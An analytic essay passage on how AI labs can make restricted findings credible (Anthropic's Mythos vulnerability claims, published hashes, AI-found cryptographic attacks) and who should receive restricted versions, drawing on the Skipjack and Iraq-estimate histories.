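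In a more measured essay on Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie said the public had seen a "highlight reel" and needed to know how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. Anthropic had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but readers couldn't tell from this how many false alarms its unfiltered output contained. By June, Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and said it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

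Three days later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. The research group combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results from a weaker early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

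Epoch AI could not settle whether Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. No benchmark was still hard enough to separate the best models. Recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is very heavily audited, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Several of the most favourable reports came from partners that had received free credits from Anthropic.

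Epoch could confirm the ability to write exploits, which mattered more for judging Anthropic's decision than the ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) named exploit writing as one of the company's main reasons for the restriction. Critics were right that the announcement alone was weak evidence, but those who concluded that it was mostly hype were wrong about exploits. Schneier's flat denial was about finding flaws, where the public evidence didn't justify certainty either way.

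The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had also tested the model directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was a step up over earlier ones and significantly better at simulated attacks that take many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn noted that the institute could not tell from these tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The report was more useful to readers than another statement from Anthropic, because the institute had much less to gain from a false alarm.

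Anthropic later published some of the figures that Schneier and Lie had asked for. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that reviewers, nearly all of them at outside firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws that Mythos had rated this highly in open-source software would deserve it, which still supports the April claim of "thousands".

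According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by 2 November. But Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, and Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first, so the false-alarm rate for the full set is still unknown.

### Actions that are expensive to fake

A sender can make a claim more believable without revealing any detail by doing something that would be a waste if the claim were false. In the cipher example, the reader put the probability that the weakness was real at 31% after hearing from the interested lab. Suppose the lab then moves its own systems to new encryption years ahead of schedule, as Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will. If a lab would do this in 60% of cases where the weakness was real and 5% of cases where it wasn't, the move is 12 times as likely when the weakness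 is real. The reader's odds therefore rise from 0.45 to 5.4, which is a probability of 84%.

The early move also reduces disagreement between readers who trust the lab to different degrees:

| Chance of the alarming summary if there is no weakness | Probability after the summary | Probability after the early move as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 96% |
| 30% | 43% | 90% |
| 50% | 31% | 84% |
| 90% | 20% | 75% |

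Much depends on the 5% figure, the assumed share of labs issuing a false warning that would also make the upgrade. The true share could be higher, because a lab willing to bluff in public may also be willing to spend money to support the bluff, or may have planned the upgrade anyway. If the share were 20%, the reader in the third row would get only to 57%.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos was also costly, and Schneier and Lie accepted it as "evidence of seriousness". But the restriction brought publicity, and Anthropic intended to sell models of the same class once it had better safeguards, so it was delaying revenue more than giving it up. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the company was also giving participants $100 million in usage credits and donating $4 million to open-source security. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried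 Mythos*, a hostile blog post, fairly objected that the larger sum was credit for the product under evaluation. The credits probably cost Anthropic less in computing power than their face value, and they can win customers. The $4 million donation is clearer evidence of seriousness, but it is small.

A company also takes a bigger risk by exaggerating when its partners are free to contradict it. Partners' agreements originally included confidentiality protections, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that Anthropic had confirmed partners could share what they found with outsiders, including the press. Fifty partners are therefore free to dispute an exaggerated claim, although those who want to keep their access may still hesitate.

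The sender can prove some claims by demonstrating the result. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) gives the example of an attack that takes a few hours to break a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys and forges signatures. A lab that wanted to hide its method could instead invite outsiders to create their own keys, then show that it can forge signatures for them, a demonstration that would be almost impossible to fake. When an attack is real but needs too much computation to run, as may be the case for the weaknesses reported in December, experts have to inspect the mathematics. According to Cryptography Engineering, even a machine-checked proof often needs a human expert to confirm that the theorem has been stated correctly.

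### Publishing a fingerprint of the withheld text

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a different one. With a good function, nobody can recover the file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash. A lab can publish the hash of a secret report today and the report itself next year, and anyone can then run the function on the report to check that the lab hasn't altered the text in between.

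For Mythos, Anthropic published 15 hashes in April. They cover flaw reports and working exploits, including attacks on browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. In mid-July, Anthropic still listed all 15 only as hashes, which was within the deadline for any flaw reported since early March.

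The company has since extended the method to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a document with the project's name, the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. When the disclosure window closes, readers can normally download the document and check it against the hash.

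A match proves that Anthropic had that exact document by the time the hash became public. It doesn't prove that the document is accurate or important. In April, Anthropic pointed out that the hashed files "could be empty", and outsiders can't tell until it opens them. A hash also doesn't prove an earlier date written beside it. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than both the date the hash was calculated and the date it appeared on the page, so a sceptic should rely on the date when an outsider first saved a copy.

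A dishonest sender could also hash two contradictory reports, one describing a model as dangerous and the other as safe, then publish whichever turned out to be right. Anthropic's ledger offers some protection, because the company says that it never removes a hash and that it marks the entries it withdraws. Readers can count the commitments it has abandoned, but for a flaw withdrawn before publication they see only the hash and a date.

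A hash of a restricted file makes the public summary more credible if the lab also promises to open the file by a certain day. Any lab can publish a meaningless string, but a lab that sets a date will embarrass itself if the file is empty or never appears. Without a date, the hash gives readers almost no extra reason to believe the summary.

Developers could use the same method for a restricted risk report by publishing its hash alongside the public summary. Officials with the full text could immediately check that they had all received the same version, and a court or legislature could later confirm that nobody had rewritten it. The developer would need to add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the public version were complete except for one redacted number, anyone could try every plausible number until the hash matched. Hashing each chapter separately would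 also let the developer release the harmless ones early. A lab that hashed a discovery on the day it was made could eventually prove how long it had waited to tell the government, without publishing the date in the meantime.

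## Which errors survive when outsiders cannot read the full version?

A lab can publish the hash of a secret report and release the file on the promised day, and the report can still be wrong. Honest authors miss some of their own mistakes and depend on other people to find them. If only a few approved readers have the full version, some kinds of mistake can last for years.

### How many readers does it take?

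Suppose a report contains one serious error, and each reader has a 5% chance of noticing it. If the readers work independently, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is 0.95^n. Five readers will find the error 23% of the time and a hundred will find it 99% of the time, which is the simplest argument for publishing.

The calculation assumes that one reader's failure tells us nothing about the next reader's. People who trained together, use the same methods or heard the same briefing tend to miss the same things. Suppose there is a 40% chance that all the cleared readers share a blind spot that hides this error. The formula becomes:

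> chance of finding the error = 0.6 × (1 − 0.95^n)

| Readers | Independent | 40% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 38% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 60% |

However many people get clearance, their chance of catching an error can't pass 60%, because they may all share a blind spot. If a hundred people can already read the restricted version, adding a hundred more of the same kind raises the chance by less than half a percentage point. Adding five outsiders instead raises it to 65%. This holds even if the outsiders are no more skilful than the insiders and just as likely to share a blind spot with one another, as long as their blind spot is unrelated to the insiders'.

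These percentages are invented, and real readers aren't equally likely to spot an error. A specialist with a 50% chance of spotting it is as likely to do so as about fourteen of the example's readers combined, so a small expert panel can easily have a better chance than a crowd. Publishing a report also doesn't mean that a hundred competent people will read it. And nobody can find an error that has left no trace in the text, such as Anthropic's failure to notice the contractor platforms when it wrote its February risk report.

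### Five experts and a secret cipher

The US government tried using a few cleared readers in 1993. That April it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly while letting police with legal authority listen in. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had designed and classified as Secret. Each chip also sent a locked copy of the call's key that only the government could open, an arrangement called key escrow. Buyers could not examine the cipher, so the president promised that respected outside experts would read the design and publicly report what they found.

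Officials invited eleven experts, who would need security clearances, and six declined. People who distrust an agency are probably more likely to refuse its terms, so an invitation like this can narrow the range of opinion before the review begins. One of the five who accepted, David Maher, was working on an AT&T telephone device that used the chip. Another, Stephen Kent, already knew some of the NSA's classified algorithms, which was useful but made him less of an outsider.

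The panel first met on 21 June and finished its report on 28 July. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, reached three conclusions:

- There was no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years.
- There was no significant risk of a shortcut, meaning an attack much faster than trying every key.
- The government had to keep the design secret to protect law enforcement and national security, but the cipher's strength did not depend on that secrecy.

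The panel was open about how it had reached the second conclusion. A full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so it concentrated on reviewing the NSA's own design and testing. It also ran its own tests, some of which took account of suggestions from Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford. But it ran the main statistical tests on an NSA computer with help from NSA staff, and compared Skipjack with other secret ciphers in close consultation with Skipjack's designer. The panel was therefore not in a good position to notice a type of attack that the agency had overlooked.

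The 1993 report covered only the cipher, so anyone who took it as approval of the whole chip misread it. The experts had also looked at the escrow system, but they left their judgment of it for a later report because parts were still being designed.

### The flaw in the escrow system

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow system the next year without seeing any of the classified design. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA answered his questions, gave him sample devices and agreed that he could publish his results. Most critics were asking either political questions or ones that only a person with clearance could answer. Blaze asked how the device forced people to include the locked copy of the key, a question he could test by sending data to the device.

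The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a valid copy, but it couldn't open the copy to check whether the key inside was real. It could verify only a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the message. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so software could generate fakes until one passed. The user could then use the NSA's strong encryption while leaving the police with a useless key.

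Blaze sent a draft to the NSA, and the *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page. NIST answered for the government on 2 June 1994 with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. NIST correctly pointed out that the flaw did not expose anyone's messages to eavesdroppers, and quoted Blaze's own remark that a 28-minute delay was far too long for setting up a phone call. It also said that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat police access.

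Outsiders could not tell whether this explanation was true or an excuse written afterwards. If it was an excuse, the people with full access had missed a flaw that an outsider found with a sample device. If it was true, they had found the flaw and decided it was tolerable, while the public debated a wiretapping system without knowing that users could switch the wiretap off. The reader model leaves out this second possibility, in which an error survives in the public's understanding even though every cleared reader knows about it.

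The flaw also weakened the panel's argument for secrecy. Brickell and colleagues had warned that if the design became public, people could build devices that used Skipjack without giving the police access, but Blaze showed that people could get much the same result with an official chip. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, because the growing database of keys was a tempting target and because Clipper required expensive hardware when software was making encryption almost free.

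### What academics found in 1998

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after abandoning Clipper. The next day, a team of Israeli academics published their first results in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. After "several hours of analysis", they reported that they could break a version with 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds faster than by trying every key. A round is one pass of the scrambling procedure, and cryptographers attack shortened versions to estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

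*Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) lists two more notes from the following week. In the second, dated 2 July, the team broke a version with all 32 rounds that lacked only three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, a basic step for combining data. An ordinary computer could carry out the attack in seconds. The team concluded in its workshop paper, *Initial Observations on Skipjack* (1999), that the cipher lacked "a conservative design with a large margin of safety".

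Three members of the team then found a way to attack 31 of the 32 rounds. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) estimated that the attack was about four times faster than trying every key, but still far too slow to use. They also explained why the attack could not be applied directly to the full cipher.

The panel's second conclusion therefore held. Seven years after publication, these specialists still had no shortcut against the full cipher. The part of the third conclusion about strength also held, since Skipjack survived exposure as the panel had said it would. That is a good record for five people with five weeks. But the panel had not told readers how small the design's safety margin was, and a buyer choosing a cipher for the next thirty years would have wanted to know.

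The panel's first conclusion was the weakest. Skipjack's keys are 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time. If the price of computing halves every eighteen months, it will take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what breaking DES cost in 1993. That arithmetic is correct, but it is reassuring only if DES was safe in 1993, and the panel's evidence for that was that nobody had shown they could break it. An intelligence agency that could break DES would have had good reason to keep it secret. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, publicly broke DES with a machine that cost less than $250,000. On the panel's assumption about prices, a similar machine would have cost about ten times as much in 1993, which many governments could have afforded.

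The forecast was the one conclusion that outsiders could have checked in 1993, since it depended only on the key length and some assumptions about prices. The panel's clearance gave it no advantage in making the forecast, and may have given the forecast more authority than it deserved.

It is harder to say whether the NSA had a gap in its own knowledge, and only the agency's records could settle the question. According to the encyclopedia article *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, the 31-round attack led Bruce Schneier to speculate that the NSA had not known the technique behind it. The agency may instead have known the technique well and used just enough rounds to defeat it.

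### Three AI results that anyone could read

In 2026, Anthropic published several cryptographic results in full, and outsiders began checking them within hours. The first two, published on 28 July, were the attack on HAWK, which was still a proposed standard, and a faster attack on a version of AES reduced from 10 rounds to 7. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type.

The attack on HAWK was easy to check because anyone could run the code. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the US standards competition before the end of July.

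Readers of the full paper could also see the basis for Anthropic's headline claim that the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half. For one proposed key size, the paper reduces the number of steps an attack needs from 2^150 to at most 2^108 by a cautious count, or to about 2^81 by a less rigorous one. Only the second exponent is close to half of 150, and someone who had read only the announcement would not have known that there were two estimates.

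The AES result took much more work to check, because nobody can run an attack that needs 2^89 cipher operations. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the model, Claude Mythos Preview, needed a week to find the attack, while two researchers who were not cryptographers needed nearly a month to be confident it worked. Anthropic put the speed-up at 200 to 800 times. Within a day, outside commentators had called this a modest advance on work from 2013 and noted that the exact speed-up was an estimate on paper. They didn't contradict Anthropic, which had already said that the full cipher was unaffected, but they told readers which of the two results deserved attention.

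HAWK also shows that open review can miss errors. Experts had been free to examine the scheme for two years, through two rounds of public review, and none had found the weakness. Mythos found it in about 60 hours, mainly by combining tools that specialists already knew. Public readers can share a blind spot too, and here a very different kind of reader found what they had missed. One copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible, while another worked out how to use it.

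### From a title to a full paper

The lattice papers of 30 November let readers compare a short public version directly with the full text. Shortly before publication, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of one paper's title to prove that he knew it. But the title was guessable, and Michael DeBono used two AI models to suggest likely titles until one matched the hash, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

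Outsiders then had an accurate one-line summary but not the paper. They could tell from the title that Anthropic had a surprisingly fast quantum attack on the type of lattice used in the new encryption standards. The title did not convey what Aaronson thought was the most important new fact in the paper, which was that the computation the attack needs also rises steeply with the lattice's rank, roughly the number of structured blocks it is built from. The standards become more secure by adding blocks, while the attack's advantage appears when each block gets much larger. A reader of the title could reasonably have been alarmed, but a specialist with the paper could see within hours that the attack could not break deployed systems.

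Some specialists had more time because Anthropic gave the results on 16 November to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of outside cryptographers. The group's statement came out on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards with the new method would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best attacks already known. The group still expected researchers to improve the method soon, but did not know whether the improvements would matter in practice.

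These reviewers were a restricted tier for two weeks, after which everyone else could read the same material. If the group had badly misjudged the cost, other cryptographers could have said so the next morning. The Skipjack panel's readers waited almost five years for access to what the panel had reviewed.

Within hours, Cloudflare agreed in *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) that existing connections were secure. The next day, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) told organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change was more likely to expose their data than the attack was. The review group agreed with Ryan about the attack but recommended slightly more action. It wanted new users to choose the highest security level their systems could support, and to combine schemes based on different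 mathematics.

Outsiders also corrected the public's impression. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of growing rumours, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, one of the main older encryption methods. With the papers available, journalists and engineers could point to what Anthropic had found.

None of this was a complete review. Anthropic had proved its results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so readers did not have to check the reasoning for gaps. They still had to work out whether anyone could turn the theorem into an attack that needs less computation, and Ryan expected it to take weeks or months to settle what it meant for the standards. CIRG also asked AI labs to share their failed attempts and how much effort they had put into them. A cipher that a strong model has failed to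 break after a month of trying deserves more trust than one that nobody has tested, but outsiders can't tell them apart if labs publish only their successes.

For the weaknesses that the labs have not published, outsiders can't even begin this kind of checking.

### Can rival teams inside do the same job?

A secret organisation can also have some of its own people look for flaws in what others design, and Skipjack is good evidence that this works. According to Brickell and colleagues, dozens of NSA evaluators tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year. The agency deliberately included less experienced people because they were "untainted by past approaches". In response to the evaluators' work, the designers changed the cipher repeatedly, removing features that merely resembled weaknesses. Those evaluators probably contributed much more to the cipher's later survival than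 the five visitors did.

The NSA may also know things that outsiders don't. Soghoian notes that it claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and outsiders know very little about what its codebreakers have achieved since the Second World War. In the model, if each NSA specialist has a 50% chance of finding an error and they share no blind spot, five of them have a 97% chance of finding it. It would take nearly seventy ordinary readers to do as well.

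Outside readers make mistakes too. If a hundred of them each have a 2% chance of publishing a plausible but wrong objection, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. After Skipjack's release, a second group of academics published attacks on shortened versions at a 1999 conference. In 2001, Granboulan's *Flaws in Differential Cryptanalysis of Skipjack* showed that some of these attacks did not work, and repaired one. For two years, anyone who relied on the faulty attacks would have thought the cipher weaker than the evidence justified. But the correction came from another outsider, who needed no permission to read the work or publish a reply.

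The 2002 Iraq estimate is a harder test for internal rivals, because they found errors and the estimate's main conclusions still did not change. The Energy Department was right about the aluminium tubes, and Air Force intelligence was right about the drones. Both were separate agencies that had their own specialists and could put their disagreement in writing, which is roughly what a secret body would want from a rival team.

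The model should also include the chance that the people in charge accept a correction. Suppose internal rivals have a 90% chance of finding an error, and the people in charge have a one in three chance of accepting the correction. The error then gets fixed only 30% of the time, and hiring better rivals can raise that to no more than 33%. Publishing a dissent doesn't force anyone to accept it either, but it lets people outside the agencies ask why the majority overruled it.

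The agencies' dissents caught mistakes about tubes and aircraft, where one agency had technical knowledge that the others lacked. No agency dissented from the sentence saying that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, because they all assumed from the start that it did. Many outsiders believed this too, so publishing the full estimate might not have exposed the mistake, though a reader who did not share the assumption would have had a better chance of noticing it.

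## Who should receive the restricted version?

The Department of Energy's experts were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes but could not change the intelligence estimate. A restricted briefing can reach the right experts and still achieve nothing if nobody who receives it can act on it, and the people with the power to act often don't understand the evidence.

### Six criteria and where they conflict

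An author choosing recipients can ask about:

- power to act: whether the recipient can make a repair, order one or stop a release
- skill: whether the recipient could find a mistake in the full text
- independence: whether the recipient can contradict the author without losing money, work or access
- accountability: whether the public can question the recipient, and vote it out or sue it
- exposure: whether the harm would fall on the recipient or the people it serves
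- leak risk: how likely the secret is to escape, and how much an attacker would gain from it.

It seems fair to tell everyone who is exposed to a risk, but weak encryption exposes nearly everyone, and each added recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking an attack method, the chance of a leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and over 99% with 5,000. It is also hard to find recipients who are both skilled and independent, because the people best able to check a lab's result have often worked for a lab or hope to. Legislators have to explain their decisions to voters, which is hard to do while keeping the information behind those decisions secret.

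These conflicts are less severe if different recipients get different parts of the finding, as the spent-fuel committee proposed for power companies. A hospital's engineers need to know which algorithm to replace and by when. A cryptographer checking the claim needs the method. A legislator needs the date of the discovery, the rough cost of an attack and any disagreement among the experts. These facts would help a thief much less than the method would.

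### Nine possible recipients

The ratings below are rough judgments for a finding like the encryption weaknesses of 2026. "Independence" means independence from the AI labs that made the discovery.

| Recipient | Power to act | Skill | Independence | Accountability | Exposure | Leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | High | High | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Civilian standards bodies | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Low |
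| Legislators | High | Low | High | High | Low | Medium |
| State regulators | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Allied governments | Medium | High | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Operators of critical systems | High | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High |
| Academic experts | Low | High | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Rival developers | Medium | High | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
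| The developer's own staff | Medium | High | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

NIST, the civilian standards body, is a better candidate than its near silence in December suggests. It can't order a private company to change its encryption, but federal agencies must follow its standards and much of industry does too. It also normally works in the open, with public competitions and comments. But it has long depended on the NSA for expertise. After a scandal over one of its standards, outside advisers told NIST in 2014 to hire more cryptographers so that it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary.

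State regulators can fine developers, and New York's can write new rules, but they have few people who could check a cryptographic attack. And if the federal government classifies a finding, state officials without a federal clearance can't read the government's account of it.

Allied governments have skilled staff and need to protect their own citizens, but they usually receive secrets on the sender's terms. In Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the centre learned of the weaknesses from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA". British voters can question their own officials about the threat, but the officials may not be free to answer. The centre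 is also part of GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, so it isn't a fully independent check on the NSA.

Operators of critical systems have the strongest claim to the restricted version, because they suffer the harm and can fix the problem. Telling a few of the largest can protect millions of people. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and that people who use reputable services with automatic updates would get the improvement without doing anything. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) relays an Axios report that the eight companies backed the government's warning after private briefings. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to software flaws in Project Glasswing.

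But choosing the largest operators leaves out everyone who runs their own equipment. In 2017 researchers told Intel about Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in computer processors, and a small group of large companies spent months preparing fixes. The news leaked in January 2018, about a week before the planned announcement. The US government's computer emergency team and many smaller cloud companies had received no warning.

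A bank that learns early about a weak cipher can repair its payment systems, but it could also sell cryptocurrency before the price falls. Any early briefing should therefore go to named security staff, who must keep it from the bank's traders. The financial industry already has an organisation for sharing warnings about cyberattacks among its members, so the government wouldn't have to build a new channel.

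Academic experts add the most when they can publish their disagreements. The cryptographers who read Anthropic's lattice papers two weeks early could do this, but Soghoian understood that those who knew about the secret weaknesses could not. An expert who can't publish is more like a temporary government employee than an independent reviewer. Requiring clearances also excludes many of the best people, such as the two Belgians who designed the AES cipher, because the United States normally grants clearances only to citizens.

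Rival developers could test their own models for the same ability and would be skilled enough to notice errors in the briefing. However, telling competitors that a model can break something also shows them what to aim for. A warning that covered only the risk and the safeguards would give away less than one that included the prompts or training methods.

A developer's own staff are closest to the evidence, and Anthropic promises to give its unredacted risk report to at least 200 of its staff. They can object before the company releases the model. But their salaries and shares depend on the company. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company, and it dropped the practice only after journalists reported it. Staff are therefore useful readers but a poor substitute for outsiders.

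### The NSA breaks codes and protects them

The NSA is the obvious recipient for a discovery about codebreaking. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test the top models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, so a warning from the agency can evidently lead to action. But other agencies could gain some of that skill by hiring. Britain built its AI Security Institute inside a civilian department, and the institute now tests the same models.

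The NSA also has two jobs that can conflict: protecting American communications and gathering foreign intelligence. Suppose it discovers a flaw in a cipher that both American banks and a foreign ministry use. If it tells the banks to replace the cipher, the ministry will replace it too, and the agency will lose a source of intelligence. Saying nothing would keep the source but leave the banks exposed to anyone else who discovers the flaw.

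The NSA both strengthened and weakened the DES cipher while IBM was designing it in the 1970s. The agency helped make the cipher's internal tables resistant to a method of attack that academics did not discover publicly until around 1990, though outsiders had suspected it of weakening those tables. It also persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough, and the short key allowed a campaign group to break DES in 1998.

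Its later record is also mixed. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could also hold a secret key for predicting its output. After the Snowden leaks in 2013, NIST told people to stop using it. This scandal led to the advice about hiring. On the other hand, in January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates and took public credit for the disclosure, when it could have kept the flaw secret and used it for spying.

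An agency with very strict security can also lose its secrets. According to former officials, the NSA exploited another Windows flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the attack code. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, criminals used the stolen method in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

The US government has a process in which several agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence. Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He also argues that people outside the national security agencies should take part in such decisions, and he seems right on both points. The NSA has good reasons to receive a finding like the one in 2026, but its double role is a strong reason for NIST to get the same file on the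 same day.

### The rules the NSA is considering

The agency may be moving in the other direction. On 6 December Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the NSA was considering new restrictions on AI research into codebreaking. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a copy of the Reuters story, describes three proposals:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
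- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The NSA has shared the proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has historically controlled the spread of American cryptography. According to the sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused their research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

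Each proposal would change who receives the restricted version. A clearance rule would let the government choose the researchers, including those who make the discovery. Private staff often need clearances for sensitive government work, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*).

The effect of a first look depends on how long it lasts. If the NSA had a finding for a week before NIST received the same text, the agency could protect military networks without gaining much else. With no time limit, it could decide whether anyone else ever heard about the weakness. China has had a comparable rule since September 2021, which requires companies to report newly found software flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in 2023 that the reports also reach the Ministry of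 State Security, which spies on foreign networks. The NSA's proposal concerns a much narrower kind of finding, but it would also give an agency that attacks foreign systems early knowledge of how to attack them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role in a podcast broadcast the same day. He called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and encryption something of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. In a longer quotation in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*, he said the government had "correctly" decided to control the order of events, the rollout, the checking of algorithms and "who sees what, when".

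Altman's argument is partly persuasive, because a company with products to sell should not be the only judge of who hears about a weakness in everyone's encryption, and it can't weigh military secrets it has never seen. But his argument leaves open which part of the government should decide, and the NSA, NIST and Congress have different interests. A government decision would also let OpenAI share the blame for a long silence. Because Altman presented encryption as a special case, his argument gives little support for letting officials decide who sees other kinds of AI risk findings.

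Soghoian predicted that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would be free to do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. This is a strong objection to permanent control but a weaker one to a delay, since even a few months' head start would help defenders who knew what to fix. But the pause also uses up that head start. One source said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to it, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, and Chinese researchers are working on the same problems, most of the lead may already be gone.

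The sources also said that AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated that their work had stalled just when long-trusted algorithms needed attention. American AI companies employ experts from many countries, and would have to seek exemptions for them or move key research to American staff. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose the right to read it. They then couldn't correct it either. Something similar happened to the nuclear industry's analysts when a regulator marked their studies as protected information.

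### Legislators who had access

Legislators do well on independence and accountability, and they control the budgets of the agencies that brief them. They can also withhold powers. In June 2026, seven Republican senators joined nearly all the Democrats to block a long-term extension of an important surveillance law after President Trump chose a housing regulator as acting intelligence chief (Cappelletti, Jalonick and Tucker, 2026, *Republican senators warn surveillance program may lapse after Trump intel pick backlash*). But that dispute was about a public appointment, and it is much harder for legislators to organise a majority around information they must keep secret.

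Many legislators don't use the access they have. Before the vote on war with Iraq in October 2002, all senators could read the full classified estimate. According to Jackson's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, congressional aides who guarded the document told the *Washington Post* that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. In a later survey by *The Hill*, 22 senators, less than a quarter of the chamber, said they had read it all. Jackson suspects that figure is too high because by then it was embarrassing to admit otherwise.

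Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, read the estimate, found it "pocked with dissent", and voted against the war. Hillary Clinton, John McCain and several others who later admitted not reading it voted in favour. Reading it might not have changed their votes. Senators who already had doubts may have been more likely to read it, and Jackson points out that even the sceptical State Department analysts saw signs of a limited nuclear effort. But senators who read only the summary gained little from having access to the full estimate.

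Other recipients read or hear everything they are allowed to but still can't evaluate it. In July 2003 officials briefed Senator John D. Rockefeller, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, on a secret NSA surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that day that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, because he could not consult his staff or outside counsel, felt unable to fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. The administration could still accurately say that it had informed Congress.

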